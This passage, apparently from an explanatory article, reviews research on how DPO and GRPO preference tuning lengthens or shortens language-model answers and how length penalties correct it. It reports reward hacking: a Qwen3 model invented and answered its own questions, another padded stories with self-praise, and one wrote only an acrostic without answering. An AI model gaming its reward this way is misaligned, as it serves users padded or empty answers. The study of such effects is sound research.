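| Qwen2 7B, chat version | 373 | 437 | 365 | 399 | 356 |

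DPO lengthened answers by 8% to 41%. Reducing the weight of the excess tokens made answers shorter than they were before DPO in all six cases, and gave the best win rates after adjusting for length. DPO's effect on length varies between experiments. Using the same preference dataset, Lu and colleagues found that answers grew by 42% for Tulu 2 but not at all for the Llama 3 chat model, whose answers grew by 21% in the table.

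The corrections have been less successful elsewhere. In *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with DPO, which raised its average response length from 6,273 tokens to 7,839. The reduced-weight version raised it to 7,445, so the correction removed only a quarter of the growth. The correction did prevent a decline in instruction following, where the model's test score fell from 72.8% to 59.7% with DPO but rose to 74.5% with the correction.

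*BA-DPO* (2026) tested the older methods on preferences from human annotators. DPO added 96 tokens to the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 68 to those of an 8-billion-parameter one. The length penalty removed 77–89% of this growth but overcorrected, leaving both models with a slight preference for the shorter answer. Down-sampling produced longer answers than DPO. At the larger size, the judge scored the methods in order of their answer length, so we can't use its scores to determine which correction preserved quality.

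### A model that questioned itself for reward

In the studies so far, the extra length mostly came from wordier answers. But Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, describe a model that learned to add new questions and answers because they raised its score. Their employer, T-Tech, wanted one model to serve more than 200 internal applications, mostly in Russian. They tested the training on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before applying it to a larger one. The scores below are win rates against a baseline model.

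| Training | Tokens, public test | Score | Tokens, company test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | 1,116 | 54.4 | 221 | 52.2 |
| SFT | 1,388 | 74.9 | 308 | 54.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2,064 | 85.1 | 384 | 57.4 |
| SFT, then DPO favoring shorter chosen answers | 2,010 | 85.6 | 375 | 57.1 |
| GRPO with length penalty | 1,274 | 82.7 | 362 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with length penalty and stronger restraint | 1,220 | 86.0 | 320 | 58.3 |

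By the paper's own figures, DPO increased the average length on the public test by 49% over the SFT model. The paper says the length "nearly doubled", which is close to true only in comparison with the original Qwen3. On the company's own requests, the increase was 25%. Changing the mix of pairs to favor shorter chosen answers reduced the average on the public test by only 54 tokens. These are means, so a few runaway responses could account for part of the growth.

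The team then switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works like the reinforcement learning in the speech-recognition study, except that a reward model scored the answers. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers. With those scores as the only training signal, the chat model learned to write additional questions and answer them.

The result resembles the 3 x 9 case, but here the model learned to continue off-task because the extra text raised its score. Such a model may produce its end token correctly after answering its last invented question, so repairing the end token or the generation settings wouldn't help. Training would have to stop rewarding the extra text.

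Tsymboi and colleagues did this with a penalty based on $L_0$, the length of a much larger Qwen model's answer to the same prompt. If $R$ is the reward and $L$ is the response's length, the new reward is

$$R' = R\,\big(1 - \operatorname{sgn}(R)\,c\big), \qquad c = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{(L/L_0 - 1) - 0.1}{0.3 - 0.1}\right)$$

where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. The paper prints $L/L_0$ without subtracting 1, which would wipe out the positive reward of any response longer than 30% of the baseline. Since it describes 0.1 and 0.3 as bounds on the deviation in length, the version above is probably what the team used.

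A response up to 10% longer than the baseline keeps its full reward. At 20% longer, $c$ is 0.5, so a reward of 4 becomes 2 and a reward of -4 becomes -6. At 30% or more, a positive reward falls to zero and a negative one doubles. Without the sign term, a reward of -4 would be halved to -2, and the penalty would favor long, bad answers. The team tried milder penalties and simple subtraction, but the model still learned to exploit the reward.

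They also made the penalty for drifting away from the starting model ten times stronger. Without this restraint, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores stagnated. With both changes, responses on the public test were shorter than after SFT, and the model scored slightly higher than with DPO. The paper doesn't count the self-posed questions, so the evidence that they went away is that responses got shorter and quality recovered.

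*Writing-Zero* (2025) found a similar pattern in creative writing, where reward models may give higher scores to responses in which the model adds praise or justification of its own work. Such text made up 22% of the average response from a model trained with GRPO on an ordinary reward model, compared with 10% for a model trained with SFT. It made up 4.5% for a model trained with a reward model that compares pieces of writing and a matching form of reinforcement learning. Unlike an invented question, a note about the story is relevant to the request, but a user who wanted only the story has no use for it.

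### Can the user set a limit?

Longer answers would matter less if users could shorten them by asking. Han tested this with the three versions of a Qwen model described at the start. One had learned to answer in proportion, one to avoid saying too little, and one to give only the minimum. All three were trained on the same 240 requests, built from 12 basic cases. Han then gave them 50 new requests with instructions that limited the answer.

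When told to cover the request and go no further, the proportionate version wrote answers averaging 22 Chinese characters, the minimal version 27, and the version trained against saying too little 40. When told not to add help that nobody had asked for, they averaged 24, 27 and 29, and the gap between 24 and 29 could be due to chance. The instructions therefore didn't erase what the models learned in training, though their effect depended on the wording.

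The difference was much larger in a 7-billion-parameter model. After a sufficient answer, the version trained against saying too little stopped immediately in 3 of 100 trials, compared with 49 for the proportionate version and 71 for the minimal one. It added 53 characters on average, while the other two added 11 and 7, respectively.

The kind of failure also depended on the instruction. In the responses Han annotated, a model told to stick to the request included too much before reaching a sufficient answer 17.5% of the time and continued after one 12.5% of the time. When told not to add help, it included too much beforehand in 2.5% of responses and continued afterward in 35%. The small model trained against saying too little often failed to give a short answer when asked to express the same information in fewer words. Asking it to drop content worked better.

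A further round of training on preference pairs could undo the habit. When the pairs favored minimal answers, the average length under the instruction to go no further fell from 40 characters to 13, and the model added only one character on average after a sufficient answer. Pairs that favored fuller answers raised the average for the proportionate version from 22 characters to 47. These tests used only 12 requests each, and an English model recovered less completely. Han notes that the example answers written to avoid saying too little were longer than the others, so the version trained on them may partly have learned to write longer answers instead of learning the intended policy.

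### When short reference answers reverse the pull

If the chosen answer is always the reference answer, the length of the references largely determines whether preference tuning makes the model's answers longer or shorter. When short references are paired with a wordy model's own responses, nearly every pair favors the shorter answer. This is how ordinary DPO cut Yamamoto and Kawahara's story answers to an average of 15 words.

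Answer length also depends on how the loss treats the chosen answer. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on the same kind of human-rated conversations as Park and colleagues. Its answers averaged 250 tokens after DPO, but 41 when they added an SFT loss on the chosen answers. In comparisons with the SFT model's answers, GPT-4 preferred the shorter answers 86% of the time and the DPO model's answers 74% of the time. SimPO reduced the average to 15 tokens, but sometimes left out the substance. For example, the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" where the preferred answer in the data offered to provide some links.

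A length penalty can make this worse. If the reference has 40 tokens and the model's own answer has 140, Park and colleagues' formula increases the pair's initial weight by almost half, even though the pair already favors the shorter answer. Down-sampling and reduced weights are safer here because they limit the influence of extra tokens whichever answer is longer.

Rewards that check only part of an answer can also shorten it too much. In another experiment at T-Tech, the reward depended on whether the response passed a program's check for a formal requirement. The system prompt asked for an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans has them. The model wrote the seven letters on separate lines and stopped without answering.

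Long reference answers tend to make a model's responses longer. T-Tech used the larger Qwen model to write its SFT targets, and SFT alone lengthened responses on the public test by 24%. A developer who wants short responses should therefore compare the lengths of the reference answers and the model's own answers before tuning. They should also measure the responses again afterwards, since Park and colleagues saw lengths double when the preferred and rejected answers in their data differed by only a few tokens.
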